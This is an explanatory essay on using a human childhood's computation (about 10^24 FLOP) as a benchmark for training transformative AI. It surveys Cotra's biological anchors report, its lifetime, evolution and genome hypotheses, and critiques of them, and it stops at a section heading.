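# Childhood as a Compute Benchmark for Training Advanced AI

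## What the childhood benchmark measures and where it came from

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, usually put at about 10^24 operations. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence use it as a benchmark for the computation needed to train a human-level AI, because that much was evidently enough for a newborn to develop the abilities of a thirty-year-old. Others think the figure is much too low, or that it has little bearing on what a machine would need. Parts of the idea are seventy years older, but the comparison became prominent through Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. (TAI is transformative AI, defined below.)

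### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. It is a unit of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a unit of speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Most quantities in this subject are so uncertain that people compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten.

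Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. People often compare parameters to the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Training sets the parameters. The network processes an example, then an algorithm measures how far the output was from the target and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This repeats an enormous number of times, and training compute is the total number of operations involved. A language model processes its examples as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

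For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has roughly 10^11 parameters. In a simple network, each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per input, so processing a single token takes around 2 × 10^11 FLOP. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Processing them all took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the computation needed to adjust the parameters.

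Producing a mind and running one take different amounts of compute. GPT-3 processes only a token or two to generate one more word, but training it required processing 300 billion tokens. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer of Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that training GPT-3 on the sort of medium-sized computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years. Developers instead use giant computers for a few months, then copy the finished parameters onto as many small machines as they like.

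Cotra compared a brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organism uses to keep going, and the total FLOP of a lifetime to the energy it takes to manufacture the organism. Building a machine that matches the brain's FLOP/s does not by itself provide the total FLOP of a lifetime. When Alexander wrote, a supercomputer in Japan already ran at 10^17 FLOP/s, about a hundred times the usual estimate for a human brain, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

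### The calculation

Cotra supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s throughout. Then:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This derivation gives only a total amount of compute. It doesn't assume how many parameters a machine would need or how much data it would have to see, which is part of its appeal and also a reason to be suspicious of it.

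Researchers dispute both inputs, though the brain's speed seems less certain than the number of seconds. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, settled on a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, which alone would put the product between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Thirty-two years is a generous definition of childhood, but stopping at 18 gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which rounds to the same power of ten. Cotra considered starting at conception and concluded that it would make no material difference either. The serious disagreement about time is whether to count only the individual's life or to start hundreds of millions of years earlier, with the first animals that had neurons.

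Multiplying the brain's computing speed by time also counts all of a child's brain activity as training. A child's brain runs and learns at once, so the total includes operations used for seeing, walking and breathing as well as for whatever changes its synapses. Developers of a neural network can count training and use separately, because training mostly ends before use begins. It isn't obvious whether a correction should raise or lower the estimate for a child, since seeing and walking are presumably also how a child gets much of its data.

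The 10^24 figure drew attention because it is so small. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, only a tenth as much. Alexander gave a 2020 price of about one dollar for 10^17 FLOP. At that price, a childhood's worth of computation would have cost ten million dollars.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine mind instead of programming it in full is as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he thought the main obstacle was the programming. He guessed that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and he thought a faster method was desirable.

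Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He therefore proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets, because then the program would be short. He assumed as a first approximation that the amount of work in educating it would be "much the same as for the human child".

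That assumption is recognisably the lifetime anchor, though Turing did not estimate the number of operations involved. He saw no need for faster machines because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this difference as a margin of safety.

Turing also noted that someone has to find a good child machine, and that the first attempt would not produce one. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this search to evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution had, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation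 that would fix it. Much of the later argument is about how much compute this search takes and whether it has to be repeated.

### Moravec and the cost of running a brain

For decades afterwards, people who compared computers with brains mostly asked instead when a computer would be as powerful as a brain. The best-known answer came from the roboticist Hans Moravec at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, a layer of nerve tissue half a millimetre thick at the back of the eye, because its job was comparatively well understood and robot vision programs did something similar. The retina appears to carry out about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. A vision program of the time needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion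 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters given the uncertainty in scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth about 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The numbers agree if Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, which weakens the check. His estimate had also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he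 recalled an earlier version that started from the same billion operations per second for the retina and scaled it up by the number of neurons. That gave 10 trillion operations per second for the brain, a tenth of his later figure.

Moravec predicted from the trend in prices that cheap machines would have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. Both the estimate and the date concern running a mind rather than training one. For training, he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to process large training sets and distil the results into programs that could be copied into individual robots. He did not estimate the total computation this would take, though it would have been easy to do. A brain running at 10^14 operations per second for a billion seconds performs 10^23 operations, and a factory machine a thousand times faster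 could do the same number in under twelve days. Hardware trends cannot show whether a machine could learn what a person learns from that many operations.

People continued to ask about hardware alone for a long time. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, combined Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS with then-current price trends to work out when hardware that does what the brain does would become affordable.

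### Cotra's six hypotheses

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) made training the explicit subject. She asked in what year an AI project might have access to enough computation to train a transformative model, and divided the question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could afford it. She posted the draft on the internet forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, warning readers that she had focused mainly on the framework and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

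"Human-level" is vague, so the target needs a definition. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described transformative AI as a program or set of programs with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution or the agricultural one. The calculation in her report uses a narrower definition. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, it counts a single trained model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. To illustrate the scale, Cotra wrote of economic growth rising from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent.

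A childhood is a relevant benchmark for AI that could bring about an industrial revolution because a trained model can be copied. One well-educated adult does not bring about an industrial revolution, and each additional adult needs a separate upbringing. Developers pay to train a model once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows.

Nobody knows which biological quantity corresponds to training, so Cotra used six hypotheses. The lifetime anchor is the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP before she raised it to allow for algorithms worse than the brain's. The evolution anchor is the highest, at about 10^41 FLOP for the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The other four fall between them. The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million). The three neural network hypotheses assume a machine somewhat faster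 than the brain and extrapolate from existing networks how much training data it would need, with a short, medium or long wait for feedback on its performance.

Cotra gave the three neural network hypotheses a combined 65 per cent of her credence, the lifetime anchor 5 per cent, and the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were too low. The median estimates for the neural network hypotheses ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The estimates for a human lifetime and for evolutionary history differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, and Alexander imagined a pessimist replying that a range this wide barely constrains expectations.

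### What people make of the figure

People who accept the multiplication can still disagree about how to use the result. One view is that childhood is a reasonable benchmark if forecasters add an allowance for human-designed learning algorithms being worse than the brain's. Cotra worked out what that allowance might be, although she doubted that childhood was the right anchor. Alexander wrote that he liked the argument more than she did.

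Many critics think that 10^24 is too low because it leaves out evolution's contribution. They argue that the structure of an infant's brain already reflects what worked for its ancestors, so the brain starts out less blank than the notebook Turing compared it to. On this view, a machine that starts from random parameters has to make up the difference somehow.

Others hold that an estimate based on biology is uninformative and could easily be too high, because the compute needed for training depends on the algorithm. A good enough algorithm might need less than a brain does, and there is no limit to how much a bad one could waste. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach on these grounds and expected AI sooner than she did. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, tries to explain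 why people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than artificial networks and, increasingly plausibly, with less total computation. Branwen guesses, though he rates the idea as unlikely, that brains train far larger networks on much smaller and more varied datasets.

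## The case for childhood as a benchmark, with an allowance for worse algorithms

### Existence proof, benchmark and floor

Forecasters use the figure of 10^24 FLOP to support claims of different strength. The weakest is that at least one learner, the human brain, reaches adult competence with about this much computation. Anyone who accepts the estimate of the brain's speed should accept this claim. In its summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI calls the brain a "proof of concept" for general intelligence. Carlsmith (2020) similarly framed his estimate of the brain's speed as the computing power sufficient to match what the brain can do. But a developer's program may need far more computation than a brain does. A child starts with a human brain and body, and adults spend years teaching it.

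To use the figure as a benchmark, a forecaster has to assume that developers' learning algorithms are about as efficient as a child's. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis makes this assumption but allows for a constant factor in case the algorithms are somewhat worse. If a machine needs k times as many operations as a child to learn the same things, training it takes k × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the effort then goes into choosing k, because nobody can measure it by studying a brain.

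A stronger claim is that 10^24 FLOP is a floor, meaning that training a human-level AI will take at least that much. This assumes that developers won't find an algorithm that learns more efficiently than a brain. The existence proof doesn't support that assumption. It shows that the smallest sufficient amount of computation is 10^24 FLOP or less, but not how much less. Suppose someone takes a hundred seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. By the accounting that gives 10^24 FLOP for a childhood, that person's brain has performed 10^17 FLOP, while a pocket calculator needs only a tiny number of operations to get the answer. Brains are inefficient at arithmetic, but they may be about as efficient at learning as anything could be. That would be a reason to believe in the floor, but it needs separate evidence.

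Cotra's probability distribution for the lifetime hypothesis initially extended well below 10^24, so she did not treat that figure as a floor. She later ruled out the lowest values, but on economic grounds. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of her method but still found it useful. Childhood gives an upper limit on the compute the best possible learner needs, but without a further premise about algorithms, it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a particular developer needs.

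### The thousandfold allowance

Despite her doubts about the anchor, Cotra tried to work out the most plausible version of the hypothesis. In her neural network hypotheses, she had assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human-designed architectures are probably less refined than the brain's. She thought the total computation for a lifetime should be multiplied by more than ten, and gave four reasons.

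Machines already learned from far more data than a person does. To compare the two, she measured data in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person can take in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years each. This assumes reading day and night, so the gap between GPT-3 and any actual reader is larger. AlphaStar went through 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, went through 200. None of these systems was transformative, and she did not expect a transformative one to need much less data.

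More data does not always mean more computation, though. AlphaStar got through its 10,000 lifetimes of data on a tenth of the FLOP in one human lifetime, or about 10^10 FLOP for each subjective second, against 10^15 for the brain. Measured in FLOP, AlphaStar may not even have been a slow learner. A professional player who has practised for 10,000 hours has used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP by the childhood accounting. That is not very far below AlphaStar's 10^23, and it leaves out everything the player had learned before first seeing the game. The data figures do raise the requirement if a transformative model has to be about as large as a brain. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 10^26 FLOP to get through 100 lifetimes of data and 10^28 to get through 10,000.

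Cotra's next reason was that the size of a model counts twice. For the neural network hypotheses she used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K and α are constants that determine how many such stretches of experience a model of a given size needs, and she took α to be about 0.8. A network that performs ten times as many FLOP per second usually has about ten times as many parameters. It then needs about six times as much data (10^0.8 is 6.3), so training it takes about sixty times as much computation, which she rounded to two orders of magnitude. If engineers need a network ten times the size of a brain to match a brain, the allowance for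 training should therefore be closer to a factor of a hundred than to ten. This overlaps with the point about lifetimes of data, since both concern how much data large networks need, so multiplying the two corrections together would be a mistake.

She also considered how human technology compares with nature in general. She likened lifetime computation to the energy it takes to build an organism, so training should resemble manufacturing, where engineers fall especially far short of nature. She relied on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who compared human devices with the organs and organisms that do the same jobs. For example, a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week for one patient, while he guessed that a kidney's work takes about half a watt. The machine costs about $1,000 per patient, which would buy 20,000 kilowatt-hours at the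 energy price he assumed, while a kidney's tissue contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. From the full investigation, Cotra estimated that human artifacts are roughly 10 to 1,000 times worse than nature in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost.

The analogy is loose. Many of the manufacturing figures are prices converted into energy, so they include wages and profits, and it isn't clear that training a network is more like making a kidney than like running one. Christiano also found solar panels slightly more efficient than photosynthesis, although far more expensive to make, so nature's good record doesn't prove that human designs must be less efficient. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, objected in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021) that Cotra had counted the inefficiency of silicon twice, because an estimate of the brain's speed in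 FLOP already includes it.

Her last reason was that babies may be born with innate priors, expectations that make learning faster. They may have some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured, where one object ends and another begins, or how things fall. If these priors are hard to reproduce, that is a reason to replace the childhood anchor with one that includes evolution. For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra assumed that they are fairly easy to reproduce and added only the compute needed to do so. Researchers might need some trial and error to build the priors in, or the model might need extra learning at the beginning to catch up.

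None of this determines a specific number, so she settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 times the anchor, or 10^27 FLOP. An earlier version of her model had used a single lifetime with no allowance. She gave the distribution around the median a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side, and combined it with her distribution for the brain's speed. On this hypothesis, there is roughly an even chance that a thousand childhoods of computation would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, but the requirement could also be enormously larger. Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's speed covers only four orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the allowance, and measuring the brain more accurately would not reduce it much.

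Epoch AI's *Direct approach*, which estimates training compute in a different way, criticised models like Cotra's for having many free variables. It also said they are hard to test because they tend to forecast only human-level AI and no earlier milestones. The thousandfold allowance has the same problem. It can't be checked against a less capable system because nobody knows what fraction of a childhood that system's abilities correspond to.

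The allowance also applies only to 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to shrink it slowly. She assumed that the requirement under the lifetime hypothesis would halve every three and a half years and fall by no more than a factor of 100 by 2100. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports an estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years. Researchers can only measure progress on things that models already do, so the rate may not carry over to a transformative model. But if it holds even approximately, most of the allowance is gone by now.

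### Why Cotra gave the hypothesis 5 per cent

Even with the allowance, the lifetime hypothesis puts the requirement far below the 10^31 FLOP or more that Cotra got by extrapolating from existing networks. She saw two ways the hypothesis could still be true.

A transformative model might be small and get its feedback quickly. She had in mind a model that performs 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, has a similar number of parameters, and learns from examples that last between one and ten seconds. With one example per parameter (a ratio she used in a rough calculation about mice), a model at the upper end that needs one second per example would take 10^12 × 1 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP, the same as one childhood. But to match people with a thousandth of the brain's computation, this model would need a much more efficient architecture than the brain's, and she saw no strong reason to expect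 that. She also thought such short feedback would probably not be enough, because a transformative model may need abilities that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning new skills efficiently.

Alternatively, the model might be large, with perhaps 10^15 parameters, and learn from far less data than the trends predict. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^27 FLOP provides 10^11 seconds of experience, or one second for every 10,000 parameters. GPT-3 had about one second for each parameter, so the large model would have about a ten-thousandth as much data per parameter. This must be possible, since brains apparently learn from even less data per synapse. They have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and reach adulthood in 10^9 seconds. But Cotra doubted that researchers could achieve this in the two to five years she allowed for building on the methods of 2020, because she knew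 of no plausible way to reduce data requirements so much that quickly.

She explains the 5 per cent weight briefly, mentioning an argument from economics and the evidence about data, in particular that training a model to do something consistently takes many more examples than teaching a person a comparable skill.

### The argument that firms would already have done it

If the lifetime hypothesis were true, there would have been a good chance in 2020 that somebody could train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and some chance that they could do it for less than the roughly $1 million AlphaStar had cost. Plenty of companies could have paid these amounts, but none had produced such a model or anything else with a massive economic impact. Cotra took this as major evidence that so little computation was not enough.

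She connected the argument to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. Under the lifetime hypothesis, AI companies and the things they buy for research would have been radically mispriced. The value AI adds to the economy each year would also have to rise very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. She would have expected AI to be earning much more already if the hypothesis were true, though she did not believe that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly.

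To quantify this, Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, AlphaStar's total, to zero and left everything above 10^27 FLOP unchanged. Between those points, she reduced the probability by less with each order of magnitude, leaving about half of it at 10^25 FLOP. She then rescaled the remainder to add up to one. The cut removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and about 10 per cent from the neural network hypothesis with the shortest wait for feedback. The other hypotheses lost less than 5 per cent each.

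Removing probability from the bottom of a distribution raises its median. With the bottom 30 per cent removed, the new median is the old 65th percentile. This is probably why Epoch AI's summary gives a median of 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis, while Cotra's allowance points to 10^27.

Cotra also counted the lost probability against the hypothesis as a whole, and described this as an update of almost a factor of two, though a loss of 30 per cent is a factor of about 1.4. If her 5 per cent includes that update, she would have given the hypothesis about 7 per cent without it, or only about 10 per cent if the factor were a full two. The low weight therefore depends mainly on the evidence about data, unless thoughts about the market had already lowered her starting figure.

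The economic argument is strongest for amounts of computation that somebody had already used. Even there, AlphaStar shows only what one training method achieved in StarCraft. By 2020 nobody had trained anything with more than 10^24 FLOP, so above that point the only evidence is that firms had not tried. A firm tries if it has a suitable algorithm, expects the algorithm to work at that scale and can find the money. At 2020 prices, 10^27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion, which is enough to explain why nobody had tried the top of the range. Cotra's cut sensibly shrinks to nothing towards that end.

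The need for a suitable algorithm is a bigger problem. Byrnes considered a case in which human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, one that people could understand but haven't yet worked out. Firms can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist, however little compute it would need, so their failure to build a transformative model is no evidence about how much compute one would take. The data objection also weakens, because an algorithm like the brain's would presumably need about as little data as a brain, and there is no reason to expect the trends for neural networks to apply to it. Byrnes offered this as a conditional argument, said that he did not exactly believe its assumptions, and acknowledged that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them.

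His reply is correct, but it doesn't save the hypothesis as Cotra defined it, because she asked what could be done with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years' work. If 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP is enough only for an undiscovered algorithm, the hypothesis is false on her definition unless someone discovers that algorithm very soon. The economic argument is a serious objection to the small model with quick feedback, since firms could have trained it with methods they already had. It barely applies to a brain-sized model that learns as efficiently as a child, where the objection is Cotra's doubt that anyone would find the algorithm in time.

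The same difficulty affects a broader argument from financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates are low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. A reply, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis), objects that they passed too quickly over how prices change. Prices change either when all investors receive some information and revise their views together, or when one investor learns something privately. Nobody can yet have learned in either way how an undiscovered algorithm works. Investors can still bet that somebody will find one, so interest rates may be some evidence about when that will happen, but they are hardly evidence about whether the algorithm would need 10^24 or 10^30 FLOP.

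Cotra's worry about a sudden jump in growth also has less force in this case, because a sudden jump is roughly what one would expect if researchers found a much better learning algorithm when large amounts of computation were already cheap. For familiar kinds of neural network, however, forecasters can now rely less on inferences from what firms had not tried by 2020. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice Cotra's central estimate for a childhood, and PaLM did not transform the economy.

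## The view that evolution did much of the training

Training PaLM took more computation than a human childhood, yet the model still fell far short of an adult's abilities. One explanation is that evolution has already done much of a child's training, so the 10^24 FLOP of a childhood covers only the last stage of producing a mind.

Almost everyone agrees that a newborn's brain is not completely blank. They disagree about how much it already contains, and how much computation a developer would need to make up for starting without it.

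### Zebras and pretraining

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts according to the rewards it gets. He wants machines to learn from experience as animals do, without first imitating huge amounts of human text. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) replied that animals don't start from scratch either. A baby zebra can run around the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does. Karpathy thinks that DNA encodes a powerful starting point for the brain's parameters. In his view, much of what people call learning is maturation, and much of the rest is closer to fine-tuning something that already works.

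Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution" because predicting human text is a practical way to bring billions of random parameters to a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. If he is right, pretraining corresponds to evolution and only the later stages correspond to growing up, so comparing a whole training run with a childhood would be a mistake.

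Zebras can run soon after birth, which shows that a genome can produce a complicated skill with almost no practice. This is weaker evidence about people. Human babies take about a year to walk, and although some of that delay is probably maturation, people have to learn reading and algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have built in. Evolution may have given people a brain that learns these skills quickly, but that is a different kind of head start from having the skills built in.

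Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and was one of Cotra's technical advisers, made a more moderate comparison in 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He was trying to explain why models need trillions of tokens when nobody hears or reads trillions of words. Language models start with random parameters, while a brain starts with regions that already connect to particular inputs and outputs. He said he didn't know the full answer, and guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter in practice. Cotra's compute estimates for a lifetime and for evolution are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so placing pretraining somewhere between them does little to narrow down how much compute training needs.

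### What a newborn brain starts with

Amodei's point about regions and connections is the least controversial evidence for innate structure. The optic nerve leads to the same parts of the brain in practically everyone, and a baby doesn't have to learn this from experience. Developmental psychologists have also found that newborns only hours old turn to follow face-like patterns more than scrambled ones. To produce this preference, it may be enough for the genome to specify two dark patches above a third rather than a detailed picture of a face. A baby with the preference spends its first weeks looking at the people it most needs to learn from, so a very small innate prior can improve a lot of later data.

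The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is also very flexible. Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that researchers can rewire parts of it. He compared the cortex to the transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, which can learn patterns in text, audio or video. If he is right about the cortex, a large part of a newborn's brain is general machinery that needs data before it is very useful.

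Retinal waves resemble training data supplied by the genome. Mice and rats open their eyes about two weeks after birth. Before then, cells in the retina fire spontaneously, in bursts that sweep across it and travel through a relay station to the visual cortex. The developing connections change in response to this activity. Neighboring retinal cells fire at almost the same moment as a wave passes, so the cells they feed can form a map of the retina. The genome only has to build cells that make waves and provide a rule for strengthening connections between cells that fire together, so it doesn't need to specify each connection. Machine learning researchers would call the waves synthetic data, meaning data generated for training instead of collected from the world. The waves also progress in stages from coarse to detailed, like a series of exercises.

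Neuroscientists long argued about whether retinal waves were just a by-product of development. Later experiments suggest that the waves have a function, though it may be a modest one. As an animal develops, spontaneous activity in its brain becomes more like the activity that real scenes produce, which could mean that real scenes would have served that function equally well a few days later. This is hard to test, because an experimenter would have to replace the waves with natural images while the retina kept making waves.

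Learning before birth adds very little computation. A human pregnancy lasts about 2.3 × 10^7 seconds, so even if the brain ran at its full adult speed from conception, that would add only about 2 per cent to the billion seconds in the lifetime anchor. The waves are good evidence that the brain isn't blank when the eyes open, but they carry very little information compared with what an adult knows. If the lifetime anchor leaves out a large amount of computation, almost all of it must be in the evolutionary search that produced the genome.

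### The evolution anchor

Cotra estimated the size of evolution's search by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems together perform each second. Because virtually all animals have neurons, she assumed neurons are about as old as the animal kingdom, around 600 million years. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the second number she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at a time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10^21 worms, this comes to 10^25 FLOP/s. Today's 7 billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, add up to about 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms. But there were far fewer humans for most of the past, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra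 therefore treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode in a population of 10^21. Then:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

At this rate, the world's animals perform a childhood's worth of computation every tenth of a second. Most of the total comes from the size of the population. A single line of ancestors with one modern human brain running continuously for 600 million years would have performed only about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. That figure isn't a serious estimate of what evolution required, because natural selection needs a population to choose from. But the other ten orders of magnitude come from running enormous numbers of small brains in parallel, and a developer might not need nearly as many.

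Cotra similarly argued that a developer could use fewer learners than evolution did and test them more reliably for the abilities that matter. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, and nothing adjusts it to save computation. Selection is also noisy, because an animal with better genes may still die in a flood. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar's whole training run amounted to less than a second of evolution by this accounting. If developers' algorithms were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish, but it played StarCraft at a professional level.

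She nevertheless left the median at 10^41 FLOP. The estimate leaves out everything before true neurons evolved, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating what their DNA did might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called leaving the figure alone "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions. She gave the distribution a long tail on the low side and thought it about 90 per cent likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020, so the anchor works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

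### The cost of simulating a world

10^41 may be too low even as a ceiling. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had counted the neurons but not their surroundings. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating an environment too, just as a program that learns Go by playing needs a board. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, had planned to work out how much this adds, but found it hard to make progress.

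Nobody knows how much detail a world needs for intelligence to evolve in it, so the correction for simulating the environment could be negligible or many orders of magnitude. Suppose the environment gets 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than half of what Cotra allowed for the neurons. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre square gets about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as much as a modest graphics card. That might be enough for a world as realistic as a video game, and it would hardly change the total. But if each of the 10^21 worms needs its own detailed patch of soil, the same budget provides only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm, less than its nervous system uses.

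Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to bound the total using the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted this energy into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, then at that of a whole human body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a direct calculation gives about 10^47 FLOP over 600 million years, since the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and a brain uses about 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt presumably counted only a tiny share of the energy or assumed a much lower efficiency. They posted the work as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked it, so I wouldn't lower the upper bound because of it.

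The objection matters only if the plan is to rerun evolution literally. A language model's environment is a collection of text files, which take almost no computation to supply.

### The genome anchor

Evolution shaped synapses only indirectly, by changing genomes, which contain far less information than the brains they produce. Cotra's genome anchor estimates how much compute training would take if developers could search in the same way, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

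The model in this hypothesis still performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but it has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. She assumed that developers would be looking for an ability that evolution selected for over whole lives, such as learning new skills efficiently, so testing each change would take one to 32 subjective years of experience, with an average of about five. Her median estimate was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Five years is 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, so that total is enough for about two billion five-year tests, or two or three per parameter.

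Her median was 10^38 FLOP for an ordinary neural network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters and a long wait for feedback. The genome-sized model has 400,000 times fewer parameters to set. She assumed that the data needed grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so this difference alone cuts the data by a factor of about 30,000.

Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, and this one would perform millions. Its designers would need to know a great deal about how a small set of instructions unfolds into a capable brain, so their work would be closer to conventional programming than to training. The usual training methods might also be unable to search the space of possible instructions. She also thought that if so few parameters were enough for impressive results, researchers would already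 be using them to save money.

Cotra found a second reading more plausible. An ordinary large network might learn most things from quick feedback, and the size of the genome might indicate how many slow, compute-heavy lessons it also needs. But mice are evidence against both readings. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If a model performs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and needs one hour-long lesson per byte of genome, training it takes 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8, or about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Cotra priced that at $2.25 million. Researchers could easily have afforded it in 2020, yet they had no model that could learn a complex new game in a few minutes.

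### What 750 megabytes can hold

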